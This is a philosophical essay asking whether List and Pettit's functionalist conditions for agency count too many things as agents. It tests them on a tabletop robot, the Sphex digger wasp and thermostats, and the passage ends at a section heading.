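# Do functionalist criteria for agency count too many things as agents?

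## The functionalist conditions for agency and the charge that they are too weak

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Adult humans are the clearest case, but biologists describe many animals in the same terms, as economists describe firms and engineers describe robots. Philosophers who want one account to cover all of these often turn to functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief, a goal or a pain because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. On a functionalist account, a system is an agent if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on the basis of both. Critics object that far too many things meet these conditions, including some that are plainly not agents.

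The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains the general idea with a mousetrap. Anything that can catch or kill mice counts as one, whether it uses a sprung metal bar, glue, a box or poison. A diamond, by contrast, must be carbon with a particular lattice, and a stone just as hard and clear but with a different chemistry would not be one. Functionalists think that mental states, like mousetraps, are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of. Suppose that some state of a creature arises when there is evidence of rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads the creature to take an umbrella. On the functionalist view, that state is roughly the belief that it is raining, whether the creature has neurons or circuits inside.

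### The three conditions

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), applies this to agency. An intentional agent, on his definition, is an entity in some environment that has:

- representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are;
- motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals" as to how things should be;
- a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so that it acts for its goals in line with its beliefs.

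In his example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there to get it. The belief and the desire together explain why he goes. Neither is enough alone, because he might go anywhere if he didn't know where to find the tea, and he wouldn't go to get it if he didn't want any.

The conditions come from *Group Agency* (2011), by List and Philip Pettit. Its first example of an agent is a small robot that sets fallen objects upright. The book defines representational and motivational states very briefly. In a review, Marc Champagne (2014) quotes its definitions, on which a representational state "plays the role of depicting the world" and a motivational state "plays the role of motivating action", and remarks that this is not really helpful. He has a point, since "depicting" is no clearer than "representing". It is more useful to say that a representational state carries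 information about how things are and changes when they change, while a motivational state specifies how things are to be and prompts corrective action when they are different. Even this leaves open how little a mechanism can do and still qualify.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, tries to set a lower limit on what counts as an agent. A sunflower reliably turns to keep facing the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent. In his view, it lacks flexibility, because an agent has to keep pursuing its goal when more than the angle of the sun varies. One goal is enough, provided the system can adjust its behaviour to reach it in different situations.

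Pettit applies the same test to groups. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a child in danger in the water act together, but their organisation doesn't determine what they would have done if they had had a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in different circumstances. Pettit's requirement therefore excludes some groups that act together, but he leaves it to intuition how much variation is enough, and a critic with a simple device in mind will challenge him on that point.

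None of the conditions specifies what an agent must be made of, which is essential for theorists of group agency because a company has no brain. List argues that companies, courts, universities and states can be agents in their own right. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational actors with aims, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. List reasons that if such explanations are indispensable, we are provisionally justified in thinking that firms and states really have this agency. A definition of agency that required neurons would rule this out before anyone had studied how firms behave. List allows at least three kinds of "hardware" (biological, electronic and social) and suggests viewing group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on people.

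Functionalist criteria this permissive are hard to limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism notes that a description purely in terms of causal relations puts no logical restriction on what satisfies it, so even non-physical states could play the roles. If we drop the requirement of a brain so that Microsoft can count as an agent, we need some other reason to exclude a vending machine.

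### Three readings of "having a state"

Whether the vending machine counts as an agent depends partly on what it takes to have a representational or motivational state. There are three ways to read this requirement, and people on opposite sides of the dispute do not always read it the same way.

On the behavioural reading, having a goal is just being disposed to respond to one's circumstances in the right ways. This behaviourist approach has a well-known difficulty, which Ned Block (2007) illustrates in *What Is Functionalism?*. The desire for an ice-cream cone can't be defined as a disposition to reach for a cone when someone offers it, because a person who wants ice cream will reach for the cone only if she knows what it is and doesn't care more about losing weight. Any accurate list of the dispositions has to mention her other beliefs and desires, which the behaviourist hoped to define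 purely in terms of behavioural dispositions.

On the inner-organisation reading, the system must also have internal states that stand in the right causal relations to its inputs, its outputs and one another. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two internal states. In the first state, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel only moves the machine into the second state. In the second state, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. The two states can have any physical nature, so long as they are linked in this way. One could label them "wants a dime" and "wants a nickel", but Block adds that no functionalist would claim that a Coke machine desires anything. Functionalists make that sort of claim only about a system with a vastly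 more complicated table of states, and the example does not settle how complicated the table must be.

On this reading, inner organisation matters, so two systems could behave identically but have different mental states. Most philosophers of mind who call themselves functionalists accept that consequence, and many regard it as an advantage over behaviourism.

On the third reading, interpretationism, a system has beliefs and goals if ascribing them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. This view descends from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of treating something as a rational agent and checking whether the resulting predictions are correct. The interpretationist ascribes a whole set of beliefs and desires at once and tests the set, whereas the behaviourist tries to define each desire separately in terms of movements. Both hold that a system's internal workings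 do not settle whether it has beliefs and goals.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) distinguishes the readings well. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Nobody knows what is in his head. A behaviourist or an interpretationist can already say that Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points. Someone who requires inner organisation can say that he probably does, but would have to examine what is inside his head to be sure.

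Commentators disagree about which reading List and Pettit intended. Their account is often called functionalist, and they write in their book that they had "gestured towards a functionalist account of mind". David Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, nonetheless classes them as interpretivists, his word for interpretationists. His evidence is mostly textual. They endorse Dennett's stance several times, and they write that although a system's make-up may give indirect evidence of how it will perform, "the performance itself should dictate the representations and motivations we ascribe". Deborah Tollefsen, another theorist of group agency, had read them as holding that a group's beliefs are realised by the judgements it forms through its internal procedures. Strohmaier considers this a misreading, though an understandable one given how many pages the book devotes to those procedures.

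Strohmaier seems right about the 2011 book, but his label fits List's later work badly. In 2021 List writes that he prefers a "stronger realist account", on which success in interpreting something as an agent is good evidence of agency but not the same thing as agency. On this account, something is an agent because it satisfies the three conditions. This matters for the objection because a realist can admit that a system is easy to interpret as an agent and still deny that it is one.

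Strohmaier thinks that interpretationism about groups is false, and his argument shows what a group's internal workings might add. In his example, two committees of a philosophy department have the same five members, and each committee can dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that a coin toss will decide whether each committee intends to end itself or the other. The coin lands, and both committees immediately cease to exist. Everyone in the room knows that each committee intended to end itself. Yet nothing the committees did towards the outside world, or could still have done, distinguishes this from the case in which each intended to end the other. Only the discussion inside the meeting distinguishes the two cases, and an interpretationist may not use it.

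An interpretationist could reply that there is no fact about which committee intended what. Strohmaier answers that the members remember how the coin fell. The case is contrived, but it challenges the view that outward behaviour fully determines what a group intends. Both sides accept that the committees are agents, and Strohmaier says that the example concerns which intentions a group has, not whether the theory counts too many groups as agents.

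### Liberalism, chauvinism and the form of the objection

The complaint that functionalist criteria count too many things as agents takes its vocabulary from Block. He called a theory of mind liberal if it ascribes mental properties to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism, and had accused those who identify pain with a brain state of chauvinism towards creatures that have minds but no brains. Block made both charges against functionalism. He argued that it is too liberal, using cases such as a nation whose citizens together run the program of a brain, and that any version strict enough to avoid this is chauvinist.

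Block was writing about the mind in general. A theory of agency is more modest than a theory of pain, so his dilemma does not automatically apply to it. But a criterion of agency can still have either of the two faults he described. It can count things that are not agents, which is usually called overgeneration, or exclude things that are, which Block called chauvinism. We can always eliminate overgeneration by making the criterion chauvinist. Requiring a brain, for example, would exclude every problematic machine, but it would also exclude every company.

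An overgeneration argument has a simple form:

1. This system meets the three conditions.
2. This system is not an agent.
3. Therefore meeting the three conditions is not sufficient for being an agent.

The argument is valid, so its success depends on the case and on reading the conditions as sufficient. List's wording is a little loose on whether they are sufficient. He introduces an agent as an entity that meets "at least three conditions", which leaves room for a fourth, but a page or so later he writes that to be an agent is to satisfy the three, and the objection is aimed at this later statement.

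A defender of the functionalist conditions can respond to an apparent counterexample by denying that the system meets them, accepting that it is an agent, or conceding that the conditions are too weak and adding another. In one of Strohmaier's examples, we can predict some of what humanity does by ascribing to it the intention to raise the planet's temperature, but hardly anyone thinks humanity is an agent with that intention. List and Pettit can deny that humanity meets their conditions, because they expect an agent's attitudes to track the facts and fit together, and its actions to follow from its attitudes. Humanity also closes coal plants, which conflicts with the supposed intention. Tollefsen adds a condition, requiring linguistic behaviour that others can interpret. This excludes humanity as a whole, which does not speak as a single speaker. If applied to all agents, it would also exclude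 infants and dogs.

A clarified condition is sometimes hard to distinguish from a new one. List's definition already requires an agent to act "in line with its beliefs", which involves some rationality, but Champagne describes the "modicum of rationality" in the 2011 book as a requirement in addition to representations and motivations. A defender who denies that a system meets the conditions should be able to name the condition it fails. If he can't, he has conceded the objection and is repairing the account without admitting it.

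Accepting that the system is an agent looks like a desperate option for humanity, but much less so for small machines, because it is unclear how firmly we judge that they are not agents. List wavers on this. He allows that agents can range from very simple to very complex, yet he also writes that some of the weaker AI systems might be "best viewed as advanced tools, not as genuinely autonomous agents". He does not say which condition for agency such tools fail.

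### Agent, conscious being, person, bearer of responsibility

One reason for wavering is that the word "agent" suggests much more than the three conditions require. List distinguishes several things that people conflate in ordinary talk.

A being is conscious, as the term is used here, if it has subjective experiences, or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that being. List regards consciousness as logically distinct from agency. Outside observers can establish whether a system has goals and acts on them by studying how it works, but experience is a first-person matter. List thinks firms are agents, but that we have very good reasons to believe they have no experiences, because they lack the dense internal feedback that he takes to support consciousness in the mammalian brain, based on current neuroscience.

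On List's account, responsibility requires more than agency. An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, has access to the information it needs to make them, and has control over what it chooses. A cat that kills a songbird is an agent, but it can't make or respond to moral judgements. A well-run corporation with an ethics committee may be able to do both.

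Personhood can be legal or moral. A legal person has a package of legal powers, permissions and duties, which legislators may grant for purely practical reasons. For example, the law lets universities own buildings and sign contracts because they need to. A moral person matters for its own sake, and List doubts that a university does.

Someone who insists that a toy robot is not an agent may mean that it feels nothing, that it would be silly to blame it for knocking over a glass, or that taking out its batteries does not wrong it. All of this can be true of an agent in List's sense, so if that is all he means, he has not given a counterexample to the three conditions.

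He may mean something stronger, that nothing can really want anything unless it can feel. This is a serious position, and a defender of the three conditions cannot dismiss it just by pointing out that agency and consciousness are defined differently. But it adds a fourth condition, which needs its own argument. It would also exclude firms and states, which are List's main examples and the reason he left the brain out of the definition.

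## A robot that sets fallen objects upright

List and Pettit introduced agency with the example of a toy robot, so it is a fair place to start testing the objection. Pettit describes the robot again in his 2023 paper. Its only purpose is to keep objects such as glasses, cups and bottles upright on a table or other flat surface. It has receptors that continually scan the objects, wheels for moving, a mechanism for grasping and levers for lifting.

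Suppose a bottle tips over at the far end of the table. The robot's scan puts it into an internal state that it would not be in if the bottle were still standing, and that also depends on the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. This is its representational state. Its motivational state is a lasting tendency to set things upright, which it had before the bottle fell. Together, the two states steer the wheels, gripper and levers, so the robot has the capacity to act that the third condition requires. If the bottle rolls while the robot is on its way, the representational state changes and the robot changes course. Pettit insists that a representation must shape the behaviour "as it evolves" and not merely set it off. Once the bottle is standing, the robot stops.

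The robot's goal is harder to locate in the machine than its representation of the bottle. An engineer could watch something change in the circuits when the bottle falls, but the goal might just be the way the program links scans to movements. On the behavioural reading of "having a state", this doesn't matter. Someone who requires inner organisation will want to know whether the goal is a distinct part of the system. If the engineer can make the robot lay bottles down by changing one setting, without changing what it registers about them, then that setting carries the goal. Pettit doesn't require the goal to be a distinct part, and he allows the representations to be of almost any kind.

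The robot can also fall short of the rationality that List and Pettit expect of an agent. In Pettit's examples, bad lighting may mislead it about where an object is, and it may knock a bottle at the edge of the table onto the floor. It would fail in another way if it registered the same bottle as both standing and lying down. We can call these errors only because the robot is supposed to track something and bring something about, which isn't true of a bottle that falls over.

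### Situational robustness

One success proves little, since a puppet on a remote control could also stand a bottle up. Pettit requires situational robustness, meaning that the system keeps pursuing its goal when circumstances vary. In 2014 he illustrated this with a robot that works in a kitchen and puts dropped things in a bin. If we see it bin one milk carton, we still don't know whether it would have done so had the carton landed at a different angle, had someone dropped a spoon instead, or had the robot been in another room. An agent has to be reliable across such changes. (He also asks for variable realization, meaning that different physical states within the system can carry the same goal or representation.)

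This requirement concerns what the robot would do if its situation varied, so observing it can provide evidence of agency but can't quite settle whether it is an agent. The requirement also needs a limit, because no system copes with every variation. The tabletop robot, for example, can't right a bottle that is in a cupboard. Pettit says of group agents that the variations must fall within the range of situations the group is organised to handle, and the same limit seems reasonable for robots. But this limit alone is too permissive, because a sunflower copes very well with the one kind of variation it is organised to handle. To exclude the sunflower, Pettit also needs the range to be reasonably wide, and he leaves the width to intuition.

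His second allowance is that an agent need only be reliable when circumstances are "normal by independent criteria". Without the word "independent", a defender could dismiss every failure by calling the circumstances abnormal, and any device would count as an agent.

### The Sphex wasp

Pettit contrasts his robot with the digger wasp *Sphex*, which philosophers had long used as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but isn't. Most of them know the version by the engineer Dean Wooldridge that Dennett quotes in *Brainstorms* (1978). The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold and goes inside to check that all is well. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. On one occasion, a wasp did this forty times.

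Pettit thinks the wasp lacks the robustness an agent needs, because a trivial change in her situation defeats what looked like the pursuit of a goal. He mistakenly says that the experimenter moves the wasp's eggs, though this doesn't affect his argument. In Dennett's account, the experimenter moves the cricket, and there are no eggs to move yet because the wasp lays them only after the cricket is in the burrow.

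Dennett draws a different moral from the story. He thinks the simplicity of the explanation for the wasp's behaviour shows that we attributed too much to her. A mechanical explanation alone would not show this, since we would still think a pigeon was clever if explaining its trick took hundreds of pages about complex inner mechanisms. So Dennett looks at how much machinery lies behind the behaviour, while Pettit looks at how many situations the behaviour can cope with. The two usually go together, since a robot that can grip any glass or bottle from any side needs more machinery than one that tips up a single kind of bottle at a fixed spot. But the two tests could give different results, and then Pettit's is the one that fits an account of agency based on what a system does.

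A more serious problem is that the story misrepresents the wasps. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, and after a few trials those wasps dragged the cricket straight in. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham got a similar result with a related species. Wooldridge probably took the story from a popular book that mentions the Peckhams' finding in the same paragraph, but he left the finding out.

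In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic experiment that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions near the burrow, in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in from one of the new positions, and five gave up looking for it. The other four did not finish, for other reasons. If we take Pettit's test literally, it seems that some members of the same species are agents and others are not.

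Wasps' prey can also disappear without human interference. This weakens the defence that a person moving the cricket is hardly normal, and that the stubborn wasps are therefore covered by Pettit's allowance for normal circumstances. Brockmann lists six natural reasons why the prey might be missing when the wasp comes out, and Walter Teschner observed that caterpillars often slide away from burrows on sandy slopes. One of his wasps lost her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, dragged it above the opening, and held it in place with her legs while she turned round.

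It is also unclear whether the wasp's repetition is a failure. Suppose that someone knocks over the tabletop robot's bottle forty times, and the robot sets it upright forty times. We would call this persistence. The wasp seems different because she could get the cricket inside sooner by skipping the inspection. But this counts against her only if getting the cricket inside is her whole goal. Brockmann thinks that going back in is almost certainly an adaptive response to prey that can easily get stuck in the nest, and some of Teschner's wasps needed to go inside to turn round. We have to know a system's goal before we can say whether it pursues that goal robustly. Pettit offers some help by saying that agents typically produce their results because something selected or designed them to do so. We can ask the robot's builder what it was designed to do, but biologists needed decades of fieldwork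 to work out what natural selection favoured in the wasp.

The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends studied another species of digger wasp, in which the female inspects the larva and the remaining caterpillars in a nest and adjusts how many more caterpillars she brings, sometimes the next day. He showed this by changing the contents of plaster nests. Her state after the visit carries information about the nest and guides what she does for many hours, so it is a better example of a representational state than anything in the tabletop robot. Pettit's principle still holds, since a creature that could only repeat one routine would lack robustness, but *Sphex* is a poor example of such a creature.

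### Agency as a thin category

Pettit is willing to call the robot an agent because he thinks agency requires little. He distinguishes non-personal agents from personal ones, which can take on obligations and answer for them. In *Group Agency*, he and List describe a person as something that can perform "effectively in the space of obligations". Adult humans can do this, and they argue that some companies can too. The robot can't promise to keep the table tidy or apologise for breaking a glass, so it is a non-personal agent. In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) calls it a "bare-bones" agent. She thinks machines could have rights like those of companies, but only if they are also fit to bear responsibility and to count as persons.

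Dennett gives a good reason to think that calling the robot an agent is more than a way of using words, even if an engineer can explain its every movement by its circuits. He was discussing chess computers. People used to say that a computer can't really think, because all it can do is add, subtract, multiply and divide. By the same reasoning it can't really multiply, because it only adds very fast, and it can't really add, because it only opens and closes switches. Yet computers plainly do multiply. Explaining how a machine does something is different from showing that it doesn't do it. Describing the robot in terms of a goal and representations is also useful, because it lets us predict what the robot will do with an arrangement of bottles that nobody has tried, without working through the program.

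Another reply to Pettit is that the robot obviously isn't an agent. Such intuitions deserve some weight, but the history of the wasp story is a reason for caution. Philosophers and cognitive scientists repeated the story for decades as a fact about insects in general without checking it. Keijzer suggests that people find it so compelling because it triggers our automatic sorting of things into agents and non-agents. If one anecdote can change our sense of what is an agent, that sense isn't enough on its own to show that the robot isn't one.

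Pettit is more willing to count insects as agents than his use of *Sphex* suggests. In 2023 he notes, without objecting, that we think of individual ants and bees as agents in their own right, even though what they do for the colony is programmed "on a more or less mechanical basis". So having a program can't disqualify the robot, or any other system, from being an agent.

### Robots as tools

List's remark that some weaker AI systems might be better viewed as advanced tools is hard to reconcile with this. The remark ends a passage about risk, where List explains why he will concentrate on systems such as driverless cars. A robotic floor cleaner or a pre-programmed factory robot can do too little to create new kinds of danger, and an automated train in a tunnel can do little harm outside it. List says only that some systems this limited might be tools, not that the floor cleaner is one.

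Still, he should say the same about the tabletop robot as he says about the floor cleaner. A cleaner that maps a flat, steers around the furniture and returns to a patch it missed copes with at least as much variety as a robot that never leaves a table. If limited capacities make the floor cleaner a tool and not an agent, then the robot that List and Pettit's book uses to introduce agency is not an agent either.

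The best way to avoid this is to deny that tools and agents exclude each other. A sheepdog is as useful to a shepherd as a crook is, and it is plainly an agent. Calling something a tool describes what people use it for, while the three conditions concern how it works. List wrote of "genuinely autonomous agents", by which he may have meant something more than agents in his basic sense. On this reading, the 2011 robot is still an agent, but List can't exclude any other machine by calling it a tool.

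Some machines on his list may fail the conditions anyway. If a factory robot makes the same welding movements whether or not a car door is in front of it, it has no state that carries information about the door. It therefore fails the first condition, and we don't need a separate category of tools to explain why it isn't an agent. But if a floor cleaner tracks where it has been, List should accept that it is an agent.

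### Acting for reasons

In *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, Herlinde Pauer-Studer objects instead that List and Pettit never connect the functional side of agency with its normative side. She agrees that beliefs and desires cause actions. For example, a hungry man goes to the café round the corner because he believes it serves food. But he can also ask himself whether he should go, or cook something healthier at home instead. His hunger is then both a cause of his walking and a reason for him to weigh. Pauer-Studer thinks agency requires this kind of assessment, and that the assessment must itself cause the movement. The robot never assesses anything, so in her view it is not an agent "in the full sense", and we can ascribe beliefs and desires to it only metaphorically.

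She mainly criticizes the step from robots to groups, which she examines through one of List and Pettit's examples. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he had an obligation not to do something and did it anyway. One judge thinks both are true, another accepts only the obligation, and the third accepts only that he did it. If the court votes on each question separately, both pass by two votes to one, so he is liable. If it votes directly on liability, two of the three judges find him not liable.

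The court therefore has to choose a procedure, and List and Pettit conclude that a group agent needs some capacity for reasoning and critical reflection. Pauer-Studer objects that they simply add this capacity to a model they first illustrated with a robot. The robot did not choose the program that determines how it turns its states into movements, whereas a court has to choose its procedure for reasons that suit the kind of institution it is. She holds that no purely functional account of such a choice is possible, because responding to reasons is a normative matter.

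The best reply accepts much of this. Even if the robot is not an agent in the full sense, it may still be one in the thin sense, which is all Pettit claims. Pauer-Studer notes that he concedes elsewhere that beliefs and desires don't give a comprehensive picture of agency. A defender can then supply the connection she finds missing. Suppose the judges on a court decide that it ought to be able to give grounds for its verdicts, adopt the rule of voting on each question separately, and correct a colleague who departs from it. The court now has a state that represents how it should decide cases and that changes how it decides them. We can describe this in functional terms without settling whether the judges' reasons are good, just as we can explain how a referee applies the offside rule without showing that the rule is fair. The involvement of norms therefore doesn't establish Pauer-Studer's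 claim that a capacity to respond to them can't be functional.

She considers the reply that the simple model is already normative, because an agent who wants an end ought to take the necessary means. She answers that this is not enough, since someone could take the means without ever asking whether the end was worth pursuing, and we would doubt that he was fully an agent. Perhaps we would doubt this of an adult human, but List's cat never asks that question either. If her requirement applies to all agency, it excludes cats and infants, which is clearly chauvinistic. It is much more plausible as a condition on personal agency, but then it excludes the robot only from personal agency, which Pettit never attributed to it.

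Her complaint has more force against List and Pettit's later claims about companies. They want to hold companies responsible for what they do, which requires capacities beyond those the robot example illustrates. The example may convince a reader that machines and companies can both be agents, but it gives no grounds for blaming a company.

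## The thermostat

A thermostat does much less than the tabletop robot, which at least moves around and handles different objects. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates, so it curls one way as the room cools and the other way as it warms. If the dial is set to 20°C, the strip touches a contact when the room falls below 19.5°C, completing the circuit that turns on the heating. A small magnet holds the contact shut until the room passes 20.5°C, when the strip pulls free and the heating goes off. Between those temperatures, the heating stays as it was, so at 20°C it may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm.

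The curl of the strip carries information about the temperature and changes with it, so it is a representational state. The dial stores the goal. If someone turns the dial down to 17°C, the strip still curls at 19°C as it did before, but the heating stays off. The goal is therefore a distinct part of the device, which we couldn't say for certain of the robot. The wire to the boiler lets the thermostat act on its surroundings on the basis of these two states. On a plain reading, the thermostat meets all three conditions.

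List and Pettit also expect an agent to be somewhat rational, and Laukyte applies their account to a thermostat that registers 15°C when its dial is set to 25°C. If it responded by bringing the room to 10°C, and it wasn't broken, we couldn't make sense of it as a rational agent. A working thermostat meets this requirement. In a footnote, she warns against concluding that the device wants anything, since we are only explaining what it does as if it were rational. An interpretationist can accept this caveat, but it doesn't help List, because on his realist account the strip and the dial either are representational and motivational states or they aren't. Nothing in the wording of the conditions excludes them.

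Whether situational robustness excludes the thermostat, as it excluded the sunflower, depends on how we count situations. The thermostat keeps the room near 20°C through a frost, an open window and a party of thirty guests. But we could equally say that it only ever meets one situation, a change of temperature at the strip. In 2009, Pettit granted that thermostats show the right pattern of behaviour and looked to how they work for a reason to exclude them.

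### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, maintained, "partly as a provocation", that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. His thermostat has the same design as the one above, but a slightly wider temperature band. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on.

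McCarthy had general rules for ascribing beliefs to a machine. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change for good reasons, such as new observations, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what it does. Under this last rule, we ascribe no beliefs to a stone, because it doesn't do anything. Complexity isn't enough for a machine to have beliefs either, since McCarthy found it hard to ascribe any to a car.

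McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to talk of beliefs to understand a thermostat. But such talk can help find a fault. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. McCarthy (1983) later found the same way of talking in the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that on a draughty window sill the control would "think" the whole room was cold.

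In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) thought that nobody could take seriously the idea that a thermostat has beliefs. He asked readers to consider what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which could be true or false, strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He considered it a metaphor to say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, and thought the metaphor comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes. He argued that a theory that finds minds in thermostats can't explain what distinguishes minds from everything else.

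Searle says the study of the mind starts with the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. This is very close to the second premise of an overgeneration argument, and he openly asserts it without argument. He also exaggerates McCarthy's view. McCarthy had written that most machines able to solve problems seem to have beliefs, and Searle took this to cover most of the machines in the room, including the telephone and the light switch.

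McCarthy (1980) replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* that not all machinery has beliefs, and that we should ascribe them only where this is the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, a child can understand that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The candle also shows that the strip can misrepresent the room, so the thermostat has a counterpart to at least one item on Searle's list, a content that can be false. It has nothing that corresponds to a nervous belief, but it isn't obvious that a company does either.

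McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to thermostats with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody would need a number system if sets never had more than one member, but the system works better when it includes these simple cases. This is a good reason to tolerate some odd cases, but it doesn't settle whether to count the thermostat as an agent. Mathematicians count 1 as a number but not as a prime, because their theorems about primes are neater without it. To decide about the thermostat, we have to know what a theory of agency gains or loses by including it.

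### Adding to the thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour. One of his examples is a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. But he also describes a simpler method, the design stance, in which we predict what something will do from what its makers built it to do. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance works just as well for a simple thermostat, so we gain very little by ascribing beliefs to it.

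Dennett then considers what would make the ascription less thin. The simple thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If we connected the same control mechanism to a float and a valve, it would regulate the water in a tank. The most we can say is that it registers that something has too much or too little of some quality. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also gives it more to do, such as choosing the fuel and buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do, until in practice we can only interpret its states as being about the heat in this room. Dennett denies that real representation begins at any particular point in this process.

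He is probably right about that, but it doesn't follow that the simple thermostat is a believer. A molehill isn't a mountain, even though there is no exact height at which a hill becomes one. If anything makes the simple thermostat a believer, it is Dennett's definition, and List rejects the interpretationism behind it. The sequence is more useful as a source of test cases. Most people would deny that a simple wall thermostat is an agent but would hesitate over one that buys its own fuel, and a good criterion should explain the difference.

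### Whether the strip's meaning explains anything

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), accepts that the strip carries information about the temperature but objects that this doesn't explain what the strip does. He compares the strip to a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would still have shattered if they had meant something else or nothing at all. Similarly, the strip turns on the heating because it is metal and touches the contact. If someone bent it with a finger on a hot day, the heating would still come on, even though the strip's shape would no longer indicate the temperature.

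Dretske distinguishes what triggers an event from what set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. A fall in temperature triggers the heating. What the strip indicates helps to explain the set-up, because an engineer connected the strip to the boiler knowing that it curls with the temperature. But this explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and purposes. In an animal that learns, the explanation can depend on the animal's own learning instead. Suppose that some state in a rat's brain indicates that a light is on, and that pressing a lever produces food only when the light is on. After enough trials, the state comes to make the rat press the lever, and it gains this effect because it indicates that the light is on. Dretske thinks that the meaning of an inner state helps to explain what its owner does only in cases like this.

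A defender of the three conditions could use this without adding a fourth. List requires an agent to act "on the basis of" its representations, and we could take this to mean that what they represent must help explain the action. The thermostat would then fail the third condition. But so would the tabletop robot, if an engineer fixed all its connections in advance. So would an animal whose behaviour is entirely inherited, because Dretske doesn't think natural selection can take the place of individual learning here. That is a serious problem for Pettit, who accepts that ants and bees are agents even though much of what they do is programmed.

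Dretske also might not exclude every thermostat. A thermostat could test several sensors for a week each, then give control of the boiler to the one that best predicts the temperature in the middle of the room. That sensor would control the boiler because of what it indicates, rather than because an engineer chose it. An engineer would have designed the trial, but natural selection similarly produced the rat's capacity to learn.

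### Pettit's argument from a single mechanism

Pettit's 2009 argument also depends on whether the thermostat's representation explains anything, but he is concerned with how the state produces its effect, not with how the device came to have its wiring. He uses an idea he developed with the philosopher Frank Jackson. Suppose we boil water in a sealed glass flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but it is still informative to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. In water that hot, some molecule was practically certain to strike hard enough. The boiling doesn't add a push of its own to those of the molecules. Jackson and Pettit say instead that it "programs for" the crack, meaning that the glass would have cracked however the molecules had realised the boiling.

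Beliefs and desires can explain actions in the same way. When List goes to the kitchen because he believes there is tea there, a pattern of activity in his brain moves his legs. On another day, a somewhat different pattern might carry the same belief and take him to the same place. From the belief, we learn that he would have gone whichever pattern carried it, which we could not learn from a complete description of the actual pattern. Similarly, a firm's judgement that its sales are falling may be in a report, the minutes of a meeting or the memories of several managers, and any of these could lead it to cut production.

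According to Pettit, a simple thermostat behaves as if it represented the room and had a goal for it, but a single mechanism causes all of this behaviour. The strip cools, curls and touches the contact. Adding that the heating came on because the thermostat represented the room as cold tells us nothing more about what happened or would have happened, because nothing else in the device could have carried that representation. For Pettit, a system with only one such mechanism is not an agent, however well its behaviour fits the pattern. He therefore requires variable realization, meaning that a different physical state could have done the same job.

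The variation in mechanism has to be inside one system. McCarthy defended his ascriptions partly because the beliefs stay the same across all possible thermostats, even though the ways of measuring temperature differ. This is true, but differences between thermostats don't give any single thermostat a second mechanism.

Even in the simple thermostat, though, the strip has different shapes at 19°C, 17°C and 12°C, all of which keep the contact closed. We could call these different ways of registering that the room is too cold. The molecules in the flask differ no more than these shapes do. Pettit could reply that the shapes are positions of a single mechanism, and that "the contact is closed" covers them all without mentioning a representation. This is a fair reply, but it means that he needs different mechanisms, not merely different physical states, and so needs a way to count mechanisms.

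### A thermostat with three sensors

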